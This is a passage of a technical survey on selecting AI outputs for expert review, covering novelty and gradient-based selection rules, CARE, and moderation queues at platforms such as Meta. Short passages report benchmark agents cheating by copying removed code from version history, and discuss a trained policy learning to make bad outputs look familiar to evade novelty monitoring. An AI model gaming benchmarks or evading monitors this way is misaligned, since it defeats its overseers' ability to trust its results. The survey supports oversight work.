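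The benefit also depends on the embedding. The 44.8% came from the guard model's activations at the last token of the conversation. Averaging the activations over all tokens gave 39.3%, and activations from the model before guard training gave 39.3% to 40.0%, barely more than the guard model alone.

### Choosing transcripts to read

Unusual behaviour in an agent's transcript can be easy to spot. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests reading successful runs with suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and runs with tool errors, along with randomly chosen runs.

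Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, look for actions that are common in one group of transcripts and rare in others, such as those of other models on the same benchmark:

1. A language model summarises each action in two lines, leaving out names specific to the task.
2. The software embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map.
3. At each point, it subtracts the average density of the other groups from the density of the group under review.
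4. It picks actions one at a time, favouring those with a large difference in density that lie far from earlier picks.

The table shows how many actions a person would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating, averaged over ten trials.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in density between groups | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Density within the group only | 1 | 62 | 4 |
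| Coverage only, as in core-sets | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Poor fit with other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Coverage did worse than random selection on all three benchmarks, though its results varied too much between trials for any of the gaps to be conclusive. It probably did worse because the cheating formed a tight cluster. Coverage takes about one action from each region, including many regions that contain only a single odd but harmless action, while random selection draws from a cluster in proportion to its size.

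In Commit0, agents rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. The method revealed that agents were copying the removed code from the project's version history, a previously unknown flaw. After the maintainers fixed this, the score of MiniMax-M2.5, an open model, fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. On SWE-bench, an AI judge, Claude Opus 4.6, called the same kind of copying routine until the researchers showed it a report of the problem.

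The method needs a comparison group and can't reveal cheating that is equally common in every group. Zhong and colleagues add that behaviour seen in very few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. In *OmicsBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents in biology, 15 clusters held only 54% of the failed attempts, so flagging everything outside a known cluster would have flagged nearly half of the failures. Three of the clusters did not describe agents' failures, and two of those were tool outages.

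### When the policy drifts

A policy in training moves steadily away from its early outputs. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) measures this movement as the Mahalanobis distance from the starting policy's answers. Suppose a feature of the outputs starts with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the team flags the most extreme 1%. If the mean moves to 2, the same threshold flags 28% of outputs, and at 4 it flags 92%, so the flag barely helps the team choose which outputs to read.

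Updating the reference data at every checkpoint causes the opposite problem, because the rule then misses gradual change. If the mean moves by 0.2 between checkpoints, the rule never flags much more than 1% of outputs, even after 20 checkpoints, when the mean has moved by 4 in total.

A team can avoid both problems by adding outputs to the reference data only after an expert has judged them. If the aim is to catch bad outputs, the team should add only those the expert approved. Otherwise, a reward hack that the expert rejected will make later examples of it seem familiar. If an expert approves a bad output by mistake, every similar output will get a lower novelty score and be less likely to be reviewed.

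Developers may also want to use the score in training, to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. When Zhang and colleagues did this, the score stayed stable, whereas it rose sharply under ordinary training. But training on the score makes a low score weaker evidence that an output is sound, because the policy could learn to make bad outputs look familiar. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* tested this kind of attack directly by generating garbage images that minimised the Mahalanobis distance, and reports that an extra processing step helped to detect them.

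## Expected change: reviewing the outputs whose label would move the model most

A novelty score measures only how unfamiliar an output is, and a label on an unfamiliar output may barely change the model. Developers can instead estimate how much each output's label would change the model, and send the expert the outputs with the largest estimates. The classic estimate is the *expected gradient length*. The gradient of the training loss gives the direction and size of the change a new label would make to the model's weights, so its length measures how far the model would move.

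For a preference pair, let $x$ again be the difference between the two answers' features and $p$ the predicted chance that the reviewer prefers answer 1. Because learning a linear reward from such pairs is a logistic regression on $x$, the gradient has length $(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$ if the reviewer prefers answer 1, and $p\lVert x\rVert$ if the reviewer prefers answer 2. Weighting each length by its probability gives

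$$p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert+(1-p)\,p\lVert x\rVert=2p(1-p)\lVert x\rVert$$

Suppose pair A is a tie ($p=0.5$) with $\lVert x\rVert=1$, and pair B has $p=0.9$ and $\lVert x\rVert=4$. Pair A scores 0.5 and pair B scores 0.72, so the rule picks B, even though the model is already 90% confident about it. Near-tie selection would pick A.

Pair B's label would move the model by 0.4 if the reviewer agrees with the prediction and by 3.6 if the reviewer disagrees. Disagreement has only a 10% chance but accounts for half of the score. The rule averages the lengths of the two possible steps because the steps themselves point in opposite directions and average to zero under the model's own probabilities.

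The score has two weaknesses. It depends on the scale of the features, so doubling one feature's values doubles the score of every pair that differs only in that feature. It also doesn't account for how much the model has already learned from similar pairs. After 1,000 labels on pairs like B, another such pair would still score 0.72 if its predicted probability had stayed at 0.9.

### Counting what the model already knows

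*Fisher information* fixes both weaknesses. It is a matrix that adds up what each labelled pair reveals about the reward model's weights:

$$M=\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$$

Each term is the expected product of a pair's gradient with itself, so the matrix uses the same ingredients as the expected gradient length. The inverse of $M$ approximates the covariance of the estimated weights. A *D-optimal design* is the set of pairs that makes the determinant of $M$ as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible. Adding one pair multiplies the determinant by

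$$1+p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x$$

This is the quantity inside the logarithm of the information-gain formula given earlier, so for a single pair the two rules agree.

Suppose A and B differ in separate features, and $M$ starts as the identity matrix, meaning one unit of information about each feature. Labelling B multiplies the determinant by 2.44 and labelling A multiplies it by 1.25, so the rule picks B first. If the pool holds many copies of both pairs and B's probability stays at 0.9, the multiplier for B falls to 1.59, 1.37, 1.27 and 1.21 after one, two, three and four labels on B. The rule then switches to A, whereas a rule based on gradient length would keep picking B.

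*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* objects that such designs keep labelling pairs whose better answer is already clear. This objection would apply to B if its estimated reward gap were 2.2 ± 1.6.

The objection is right about B itself, but a more precise estimate of B's gap can help with other pairs. B's answers differ by 4 units of the first feature, so that feature's weight is 0.55 ± 0.4. If the second feature's weight is known to be 0.5, an answer one unit better on the first feature and one unit worse on the second has a gap of 0.05 ± 0.4, and more labels on B could settle which answer reviewers would prefer. The paper's full algorithm allows for this because it can label any pair that narrows the unsettled intervals, but its greedy rule ignores settled pairs as long as one unsettled pair remains.

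### Influence functions

A label can change the model a great deal without improving it on the outputs that matter to the team. *Influence functions*, which come from robust statistics, estimate the effect on a chosen set of target outputs. If $g_{\text{label}}$ is the gradient from a new label and $g_{\text{target}}$ is the gradient of the loss on the target outputs, the change in the target loss is approximately

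$$\Delta L_{\text{target}}\approx-\,g_{\text{target}}^\top\,M^{-1}\,g_{\text{label}}$$

For a linear reward model trained on preference pairs, $M$ is the Fisher information matrix. A negative result means the label would help. The formula assumes that one label moves the model only slightly, so it is least reliable for the labels that would move it most.

There is a further problem when the expert has not yet given the label. The two possible gradients cancel on average, so the expected influence of every candidate is zero. A team can instead calculate how much a label would reduce the variance of the predicted reward gap on a target pair with feature difference $t$:

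$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(t^\top M^{-1}x)^2}{1+p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x}$$

Suppose the team's users mostly see pairs of answers that differ by 0.2 in the first feature and 1 in the second. The table compares the rules on A and B.

| Score | Pair A (tie) | Pair B (90% confident) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gradient length | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Factor for the determinant, one unit of information on each feature | 1.25 | 2.44 |
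| Factor for the determinant, 100 units on B's feature | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| Reduction in variance on the target pairs, one unit on each feature | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last rule picks A because B's feature hardly varies among the target pairs. The quality of its choice depends on the target set, so if the team draws the targets from last month's outputs, the rule gives little weight to a failure that appeared this week.

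### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 7 billion weights, the gradient for one answer has 7 billion entries and the full matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$. Most methods therefore use only the final layer, whose inputs serve as the features. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for Llama 7B, so the matrix has about 17 million entries. *Reviving The Classics* suggests that this works because the features of pretrained models already have a nearly linear relationship to what the reward should measure.

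Finding the best set of 500 pairs among thousands is also infeasible, because there are too many combinations. *Reviving The Classics* approximates the best set by starting with every pair included and calculating how sensitive the determinant is to each pair's weight. It then ranks pairs by $p(1-p)\,x^\top M^{-1}x$, with $M$ computed over the whole pool, so pairs whose two outputs differ in a common way score low. But two copies of the same unusual pair get the same high score, so both can enter the batch.

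Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients from more of the network. Their rule picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{(g_1-g_2)^\top V^{-1}(g_1-g_2)}$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two answers' implicit rewards, and $V$ adds up the products of such differences over the pairs already chosen. With a linear reward, $g_1-g_2$ is just $x$, so this is the D-optimal score without the factor $p(1-p)$. A near-tie and a confident pair with the same feature difference therefore score the same.

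To reduce computation and storage, Lin and colleagues compute gradients only for LoRA weights, which are small matrices added to a model for fine-tuning and amount to 1–2% of its size. For a 7-billion-weight model, storing these gradients for 3,000 answers would take roughly 0.8 to 1.7 terabytes. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shrinks it to 8,192 numbers, reducing the total to about 0.1 gigabytes. This *random projection* roughly preserves the products between gradients that the rule uses. In their tests, keeping fewer numbers gave worse results and keeping more gave no improvement. The largest remaining computation is running the model forward and backward on every candidate answer.

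Lin and colleagues also found that an answer's length affects the size of its gradient, although the paper contradicts itself on whether longer answers have smaller or larger gradients. They scale every gradient to the same size, which improved results on long answers to questions and made little difference on short summaries. After this scaling, the score depends only on the directions of the gradients, so it is closer to a novelty score than to a measure of how far a label would move the model.

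### Tests on reward models and preference training

*Reviving The Classics* compared eight rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, using features from three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, 500 random prompts gave 22,500 possible pairs, from which the researchers drew 20,000 at random. Each rule chose between 125 and 1,000 of those, and an existing reward model labeled them. The researchers then measured how well the newly trained reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top choice was.

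Over five runs, D-optimal design and a version of it that also counts earlier labels did best, and their results varied less between runs than those of near-tie selection, selection by widest reward gap, core-sets and a batch version of BALD. The D-optimal methods did better with smaller rounds and more frequent retraining. Retraining took only minutes because the reward model was a small network on fixed features. The paper shows the gains as learning curves but doesn't report how many labels the methods saved compared with random selection.

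The same study tried comparisons between answers to different prompts, which helped every rule, near-tie selection most. These comparisons also show how rewards compare across prompts, which ordinary preference pairs can't determine. But the labels came from a reward model, which can score any two texts, while an expert might find it hard to say whether an answer about ibuprofen is better than one about blood pressure.

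*Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies D-optimal design to the last layer of the policy. One version chooses which pairs people should label. The other chooses a training subset from pairs that already have labels, which saves computing time but no expert work. Kveton and colleagues prove that the error in the predicted log-odds shrinks in proportion to $d/\sqrt n$, for $d$ features and $n$ labels, if the prompts and answers are varied enough. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many labels. Ordinary logistic regression on varied, randomly chosen pairs improves at the same $1/\sqrt n$ rate, so the proof alone doesn't show that choosing pairs this way reduces the number of labels needed. Kveton and colleagues report that their algorithms perform well in practice on language models.

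*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, 2025) proves that in some problems no method, including these rules, can bring the policy's shortfall below the order of $d/\sqrt T$ with $T$ labels. The paper's own rule, which selects the prompts with the most uncertain preferences, nearly matches this limit. Larger reductions in labelling are possible only when the problem is favourable, for example when most pairs are easy to judge and only a few are close.

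Lin and colleagues tested their gradient rule with three open policies of 2 to 7 billion parameters, on Reddit summaries and on long answers to questions. In each round, the policy wrote three answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and each rule chose 50 of the resulting 3,000 pairs. Policies trained on the gradient rule's pairs generally earned higher average rewards than those trained on random pairs, though with Llama 2 on one task the rules ended with about the same reward. As in *Reviving The Classics*, the results are given as curves, without a count of labels saved. A reward model trained on human preferences supplied the labels and also scored the final policies on 100 prompts, so the tests don't show whether experts would agree.

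Lin and colleagues also tested the Muldrew method, whose definition is disputed. Like Oh and colleagues, they describe it as favouring wide reward gaps. It did well with Gemma but worse than random selection with Llama 2. They suggest wide gaps are useful early on, when many of the model's confident predictions are wrong, but not once most of them are right.

In another experiment, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one Gemma model on two different halves of a dataset, then trained both versions on each of three sets of preference pairs. The set that gave the second version its best win rate gave the first version its worst. Labels that change one model a lot may therefore do little for its successor.

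### Correcting a policy that trains on its own majority answers

Besides preference pairs, experts can supply correct answers to math problems, and a program then checks the policy's attempts against them. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (May 2026) examines which problems to send to experts when a team can get answers to only 20% of them.

Without a known correct answer, developers can have the model attempt a problem eight times and treat the most common answer as correct. When the researchers trained models this way, performance rose, then collapsed. The majority answers became less accurate before each collapse, because training on a wrong majority answer makes the model give that answer more often. When they excluded the problems with wrong majority answers, training stayed stable. This supports Althoubi's warning that such training can reinforce repeated errors.

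The training method rewards each attempt by comparing it with the other attempts on the same problem. An attempt's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The *corrective advantage gap* measures how much the correct answer would change these advantages:

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde A\rVert$$

$A$ lists the eight advantages computed with the correct answer, and $\tilde A$ lists those computed with the majority answer. In the paper's example, eight attempts gave the answers 3, 4, none, 4, 10, none, 6 and 3. The majority answer was 3, but the correct answer was 6. With 3 as the answer, the first and last attempts have an advantage of 1.73 and the rest −0.58. With 6, the seventh attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and the rest −0.38. The gap between $A$ and $\tilde A$ is 4.41.

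The gap is zero when the majority is right. It also has a blind spot that follows from the formula:

| The eight attempts | Gap |
|---|---|
| Majority answer is correct | 0 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, three are correct | 5.66 |
| Five give the same wrong answer, none is correct | 2.83 |
| All eight give the same wrong answer | 0 |

In the last row, every attempt earns the same reward under either answer, so all the advantages are zero and the expert's answer doesn't affect training. The rule gives errors in this row the lowest priority, and agreement and semantic entropy also miss them. Finding them requires another rule.

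The paper also links the gap to the direction of training. If the gradients of the eight attempts are equally long and orthogonal, the cosine of the angle between the correct update and the majority-vote update is $1-s^2/16$. This is −0.22 in the example, so the majority-vote update moves the policy slightly in the wrong direction. In general, the paper proves only an upper limit on the cosine, which depends on the condition number of the matrix of the gradients' inner products. With a condition number of 10, the limit in the example is 0.73, which rules out very little.

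### Predicting the gap before asking

Computing the gap requires the correct answer, which the team is trying to avoid buying. The paper's method, CARE, instead predicts the gap with two small classifiers. Their inputs include the policy's internal activations, the lengths of the attempts, and how the answers split.

1. The first classifier estimates the chance that the majority answer is right. CARE keeps the 10% or 25% of mathematics problems with the highest estimates, depending on the model, and trains on their majority answers with reduced weight.
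2. For the other problems, the second classifier assumes that the majority is wrong and predicts how many of the remaining attempts are right. Each possible number implies a known gap, so CARE can compute an expected gap.
3. The problems with the highest expected gaps go to annotators, up to the budget, and CARE drops the rest from that training step.
4. The new answers train both the policy and the classifiers.

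Suppose five attempts share an answer, and that answer is wrong. If zero, one, two or three of the other attempts are right, the gap is 2.83, 4.88, 5.28 or 5.66. If the predicted probabilities of these four cases are 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the expected gap is 4.2.

The next table gives the average percentage of problems solved across six mathematics benchmarks, with correct answers for 20% of the training problems in each batch.

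| Policy | Majority answers only | Random 20% | Largest true gaps | CARE | Correct answers for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Phi-4 mini | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |

CARE beat random selection by 3 to 8 points. The difference was much larger on logic puzzles, where Qwen3 8B solved 10.5% with random selection, 91.0% with CARE and 92.7% with full labelling. For the smallest model, CARE matched full labelling on mathematics with 40% of the answers labelled.

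Selection accounts for only part of these gains. The random baseline also trained on the majority answers to the other 80% of problems, including the wrong answers that cause collapse, whereas CARE dropped the doubtful ones. CARE even beat the rule that selected problems by their true gaps but kept all the remaining majority answers. Dropping the unlabelled problems improved all the baselines. CARE still beat most of them, and it did worse when random choice replaced its second classifier, but the paper shows these comparisons only as plots.

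CARE added about 8% to the training time compared with random selection. The 20% labelling figure may be too low, because training passed through the data twice and requested answers batch by batch, so up to 40% of the distinct problems could have needed an answer. The researchers also hand-tuned the share of majority answers to keep for each model. They tested CARE only on mathematics and logic, with models of at most 8 billion parameters.

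### Outliers and mistaken labels

A large expected change is not always useful. Suppose a garbled answer differs so much from its rival that $\lVert x\rVert=20$, and the model gives a 98% probability that reviewers will reject it. Its expected gradient length is 0.78, larger than for A or B, though the expert would almost certainly confirm the prediction. D-optimal design also favours such pairs, because the model's parameters are uncertain in the direction in which they differ. Scaling gradients to length 1 limits this advantage, and a rule with target outputs removes most of it if the targets include nothing similar.

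Mistaken labels are harder to guard against, because the labels that move the model most are the ones that contradict it. Suppose the model's prediction is wrong for 10% of pairs like B, and the expert mislabels 5% of all pairs. The expert's label will then contradict the prediction on 14% of these pairs, and about a third of those contradictions will be mistakes. Each mistake moves the model nine times as far as a correct label that confirms the prediction. If a second expert checks only the contradictions, and errs independently at the same rate, about 2% of the contradictions that both experts confirm will be mistakes. This requires one extra label for about every seven pairs, and it doesn't help when both experts share the same mistaken belief.

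A team with a small set of carefully checked verdicts can use influence functions to check its existing labels for mistakes. It can look for the labels that raise the loss on that set and ask an expert to review those first.

CARE's training method is less exposed to this problem. If an annotator supplies a wrong answer that matches none of the eight attempts, every attempt earns zero and the policy doesn't change. A wrong answer does harm only when it matches an attempt, because the rule then rewards that attempt.

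## Expected stakes and the review queues of content platforms

Rules based on uncertainty, novelty or expected change give the same weight to a wrong film date and a wrong drug dose. An organisation that reviews outputs to prevent harm can rank them by *expected stakes* instead, meaning the harm that a minute of expert time is likely to prevent:

$$\text{score}=\frac{P(\text{wrong})\times\text{harm if it stands}\times P(\text{review prevents the harm})}{\text{minutes of expert time}}$$

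Suppose output A has a 30% chance of being wrong and would do 1 unit of harm if it were, while output B has a 2% chance and would do 100 units. Each takes one minute to review, and review always prevents the harm. Reviewing A prevents an expected 0.3 units of harm per minute and reviewing B prevents 2, so the expert should review B first. Uncertainty sampling picks A, because 30% is closer to one half than 2%. If B took ten minutes to review, reviewing it would prevent only 0.2 units per minute, and A should go first.

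### When the harm estimate is off by a factor of ten

Harm is usually the least certain part of the score, and a tenfold mistake can reverse the order:

| True harm | A's score | B's score | Should go first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As estimated (A 1, B 100) | 0.3 | 2 | B |
| B's harm is only 10 | 0.3 | 0.2 | A |
| A's harm is 10 | 3 | 2 | A |
| B's harm is 1,000 | 0.3 | 20 | B |

For a single choice, underrating B's harm is worse than overrating it. If B's true harm is 10, reviewing it first prevents 0.2 units of harm instead of 0.3, a loss of 0.1. An expert who wrongly believes that B's harm is 10 reviews A and prevents 1.7 fewer units of harm than reviewing B would have.

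In a long queue, overrated items collect at the top, as they do when a team sorts by reward. Suppose a pool holds 980 outputs like A and 20 like B, and the expert can review 50. The harm estimate is ten times too high for 5% of the outputs of each kind, ten times too low for another 5%, and right for the rest. The 49 overrated A outputs score 3, ahead of the correctly rated B outputs at 2. The queue then contains those 49 and a single B, no more than a random draw of 50 would contain on average. If the errors were only fivefold, the overrated A outputs would score 1.5, and the queue would contain 19 of the 20 B outputs. Rough harm estimates are good enough as long as their errors stay below a factor of 6.7, the ratio between the true scores of B and A.

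Small probabilities are also hard to estimate. If experts have checked 100 outputs like B and found two errors, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 0.2% to 7%, so B's score could be anywhere from 0.2 to 7.

### How Meta ranks posts

Social media platforms have run queues of this kind at large scale for years. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Facebook staff about a simulator for the company's review queues, describes a score close to the one above. The paper defines the *review value* of a post as the rate of bad experiences that a review prevents, relative to its cost and effort. A simple version depends on the post's predicted views, the severity of the violation and the review time.

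Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, most of whom worked at Meta, Facebook's parent company, describe the ranking itself. Software removes posts that clearly break the rules and sends a subset of the doubtful ones to people. As of December 2021, around 15,000 reviewers checked over 2 million pieces of content a day, or roughly 130 each. The ranking score is the *integrity value*:

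$$\text{integrity value}=(\text{predicted future views}+\text{constant})\times\text{severity}$$

A post that breaks no rule has a severity of zero, so its predicted severity already accounts for the likelihood of a violation. Adding the constant to predicted views raises the ranking of severe posts that few people will see. Suppose one post has 20,000 predicted views and an expected severity of 0.1, and another has 50 predicted views and an expected severity of 30. Without the constant, the first scores 2,000 and the second 1,500. With a constant of 1,000, they score 2,100 and 31,500.

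Makhijani and colleagues also simulated a queue for monitoring posts that spread fast, whether or not a classifier flags them. The queue multiplies a post's predicted views by a weight if the post is about civic matters, health or COVID-19. As the weight rose, reviewers covered more of those topics and less of the most-viewed content overall. A weight of 4 achieved at least half of the possible gain on those topics with a modest loss elsewhere.

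### One queue from many classifiers

Meta has many classifiers, such as one for nudity and another for hate speech, and a score of 0.9 from one may not mean the same as 0.9 from another. The company first gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers, but fixed shares couldn't adapt to changing trends. It then moved to a single classifier for all types, which was better overall but less precise on particular violations.

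Avadhanula and colleagues' system keeps all the classifiers and learns how to rescale each one's scores. It divides each classifier's scores into ranges and estimates, for each range, how much severity reviewers have found per unit of score. It then multiplies each score by the estimate for its range and uses the highest result as the post's predicted severity.

Suppose classifier A gives a post 0.9 and classifier B gives it 0.4. Reviewers have found 0.2 units of severity per unit of A's score and 0.8 per unit of B's. Multiplying each score by its factor gives 0.18 for A and 0.32 for B, and the system ranks the post by the higher result. A new classifier, C, gives the post 0.5, with an estimated factor of 0.4 and a margin of error of 0.5. The system uses the top of that interval, 0.9, which gives C a rescaled score of 0.45 and moves the post up. Reviewers therefore see posts that C flags,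 and their verdicts narrow the margin. An algorithm that balances trying uncertain options against using known good ones is called a *bandit*.

The system updated its factors every five minutes and gave older verdicts less weight, which helped when new kinds of abuse appeared. After the 2021 European football championship final, for example, a wave of racist comments about Black players used emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Staff wrote a rule for the combination of those emojis and football, and the bandit estimated the rule's reliability from reviewers' verdicts.

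In an August 2021 test, reviewers handled 963,908 jobs ranked by the bandit and 1,184,526 ranked by the single classifier. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit raised the total integrity value by 13%, with a 95% interval from 0.9% to 25.2%. The gain is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Integrity value also depends on predicted views, and nobody can observe how many views a removed post would have had.

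### Reviewing now or waiting

A post does harm as people see it, so its place in the queue should change while it waits. Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues (2025), in *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs*, list three rules that platforms use:

- Rank by the probability of a violation.
- Multiply that probability by the views in the last period.
- Multiply it by the predicted remaining views.

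The last two rules can go wrong when the spread of a post is uncertain, as an example from the paper shows. In every period, one text post and one video arrive, and a reviewer can check one item. A text post does 2 units of harm in each of five periods. A video does 3 units in its first period. After that, half of the videos do no more harm and the other half do 6 units in each of the next four periods. A new video has higher current harm than a new text post (3 against 2) and higher expected total harm (15 against 10), so both rules send every new video to the reviewer. Every text post then does its full 10 units of harm, for a total of 10 units per period.

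The reviewer can do better by waiting one period to see which videos take off. Each video then does 3 units of harm. The reviewer stops a viral video in half of the periods and checks a new text post in the other half. The total falls to 3 + 5 = 8 units per period.

Gocmen and colleagues turn this into a simple score:

$$P(\text{violation})\times\big(\text{views in the last period}+\text{predicted }\min(\gamma,\text{remaining views})\big)$$

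The cap $\gamma$ limits how much a small chance of going viral can raise a post's rank, because a reviewer can still step in if the post does go viral. In simulations with real view histories of YouTube videos and artificial violation probabilities, the score reduced views of violating content by at least 3.6% compared with existing rules, over a wide range of reviewer capacity. It matched those rules with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours. Two of the four researchers work at Meta, but the paper reports no live test.

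### Full queues and posts that nobody reviews

Delay also depends on how busy the reviewers are. In one of Makhijani and colleagues' simulations, moving a queue to a different team raised the workload from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, while the available reviewer hours stayed at 1,660. Reviewers went from 96.4% to 99.6% busy, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds. This roughly matches the simplest model in queueing theory, in which the average time in the system is inversely proportional to the spare capacity. In the simulation, spare capacity fell from 59 hours to 7.

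In another simulation, the better way to divide reviews between queues depended on the number of reviewers. Most of the valuable jobs were in groups A and C. Ranking the groups strictly as A, B, C prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce. With more reviewers, giving 60% of the reviews to A and C together and 40% to B did better, because strict ranking left C until last.

In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose sending a post to reviewers only if the expected loss that review would avoid, times a constant, is at least the number of similar posts already waiting. When reviewers are busy and the queue is long, this rule admits only the posts for which review would avoid the most loss. Platforms typically ignore the queue and send a post to reviewers if its predicted harm lies between two fixed thresholds. In a simulation where capacity switched between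 nine reviewers and two, Lykouris and Weng's rule did much better than rules that ignored the queue.

The paper also shows how a queue based on stakes can leave a whole category without labels. Reviewers' verdicts train the classifier, but only posts that reach a reviewer get a verdict, a problem known as *selective labels*. Lykouris and Weng simulated two types of post:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
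| Chance that a post is harmful | 50% | 95% |
| Periods for which users see it | 10,000 | 1,000 |

The system has to learn these chances from reviews. It uses optimistic estimates of what a review would gain, which usually ensures that an algorithm tries every option. But type 1 posts stay visible for ten times as long, so more of them enter the queue, and the reviewer always takes the next post from whichever type has more waiting. Over 100,000 periods, about 38,000 type 2 posts arrived, and the reviewer checked none of them. The system never learned that nearly all of them were harmful, although a few dozen labels would have been enough for it to start removing them automatically.

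Lykouris and Weng address this problem with a second queue for posts whose label would settle how to classify their type. The queue holds at most one post at a time and takes priority over the main queue. With it, the system identified type 2 posts as harmful early on. The expected-stakes score has the gap that this queue fills, because it counts only the harm that a review prevents directly and omits how the verdict could improve the grader.

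### Uncertain comments or toxic ones

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares uncertainty ranking with another common rule, which sends moderators the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. The Google researchers trained classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments, 9.6% of which were toxic. They tested the classifiers on similar comments and on a large collection of comments from about 50 news sites, roughly 2.5% of which were toxic. Simulated moderators reviewed between 0.1% and 20% of the comments and were assumed to make no mistakes.

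The paper's measure, *review efficiency*, is the share of reviewed comments that the model would have classified wrongly. It is the precision of the selection rule, and it links directly to the accuracy of the whole system:

$$\text{combined accuracy}=\text{model accuracy}+\text{share reviewed}\times\text{review efficiency}$$

If a model is 96% accurate and moderators review 5% of comments with an efficiency of 40%, the combined accuracy is 98%.

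Ranking comments by uncertainty rather than toxicity gave the combined system of model and moderators a higher AUROC for every type of model and at every review capacity tested. The paper reports that uncertainty ranking also raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points, though toxicity ranking was more efficient when moderators could review a large share of comments. On Wikipedia comments, changing the review rule improved the combined system more than any change to the model did. This suggests that a team with a decent grader should try a different review queue before training a new grader.

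The result depends on what happens to a comment that nobody reviews. In these tests, the system acted on the model's prediction, so a comment with a 95% chance of being toxic was already classified as toxic, and reviewing it had only a 5% chance of correcting an error. Reviewing a comment at 50% had a 50% chance. If only a moderator can remove comments, every unreviewed comment stays up, and leaving up the 95% comment has a 95% chance of being wrong. Ranking by toxicity is then the better rule. Kivlichan and colleagues suggest mixing the two rules for platforms that require a moderator's approval. The probability in the expected-stakes score should likewise be the chance that the default outcome is wrong, which may differ from the chance that the output is bad.

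These tests also counted every error equally, so they say nothing about how uncertainty ranking would compare with a ranking by stakes.

### Escalating from language-model moderators

Platforms now also use language models as moderators. In *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), Bachar, Levi and colleagues, most of whom work at the vendor Zefr, trained a small classifier, or *meta-model*, to predict when such a moderator is wrong. Its inputs are the probabilities of the possible verdicts, the moderator's stated confidence, and whether the moderator chose one of two special answers instead of yes or no. One means that evidence is missing, and the other means that the policy doesn't settle the case. Bachar and colleagues would send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and use the unsettled cases to update the policy, which is also the right response when unclear guidelines make experts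 disagree.

Bachar and colleagues tested the method with nine models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and Llama families as moderators, on 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The meta-model sends a moderator's verdict to a human if the verdict's estimated chance of being right falls below a threshold. They chose the threshold to minimise cost, and set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error. They based the cost of an error on the customers a business would lose, so the harm to people who saw the post counts only indirectly.

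For GPT-4o mini on the texts, the reported cost was $127 when the platform trusted every verdict, $132 with the best simple uncertainty rule and $38 with the meta-model. But the paper's formula counts the saving from each caught error twice, because it leaves the error's cost out of the total and then subtracts that cost as well. The table recalculates the costs without the second subtraction, using the number of caught errors that the paper's scores imply. Its unit is the cost of one error in the paper's setting. The test set had 900 items with 150 errors.

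| Rule | Reviews | Errors caught | Cost | Cost if errors were ten times as expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust every verdict | 0 | 0 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Smallest gap between the top two verdicts | 331 | 117 | 245 | 542 |
| Meta-model | 148 | 105 | 140 | 545 |
| Review everything | 900 | 150 | 576 | 576 |

At the paper's prices, the meta-model saves about 7% compared with trusting every verdict, although the reported costs suggest 70%. A review costs 0.64 times as much as an error, so reviewing saves money only if more than 64% of the reviewed verdicts are wrong. That share was 71% for the meta-model and 35% for the simple rule. The meta-model is still the better filter, since it caught nearly as many errors with fewer than half the reviews. If errors cost ten times as much, the two rules cost about the same at these thresholds, because the 12 extra errors the simple rule catches offset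 the cost of its 183 extra reviews.

By the paper's formula, the meta-model cost less on videos than the best simple rule for six of the nine moderators, but for two of the nine it cost more than trusting every verdict. Bachar and colleagues note that real costs vary with the severity of the error and the reviewer's expertise, while their model uses one fixed cost for errors and another for reviews. Their method therefore can't send a doubtful verdict on child safety to a human more readily than an equally doubtful one on alcohol.

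### What public reports measure

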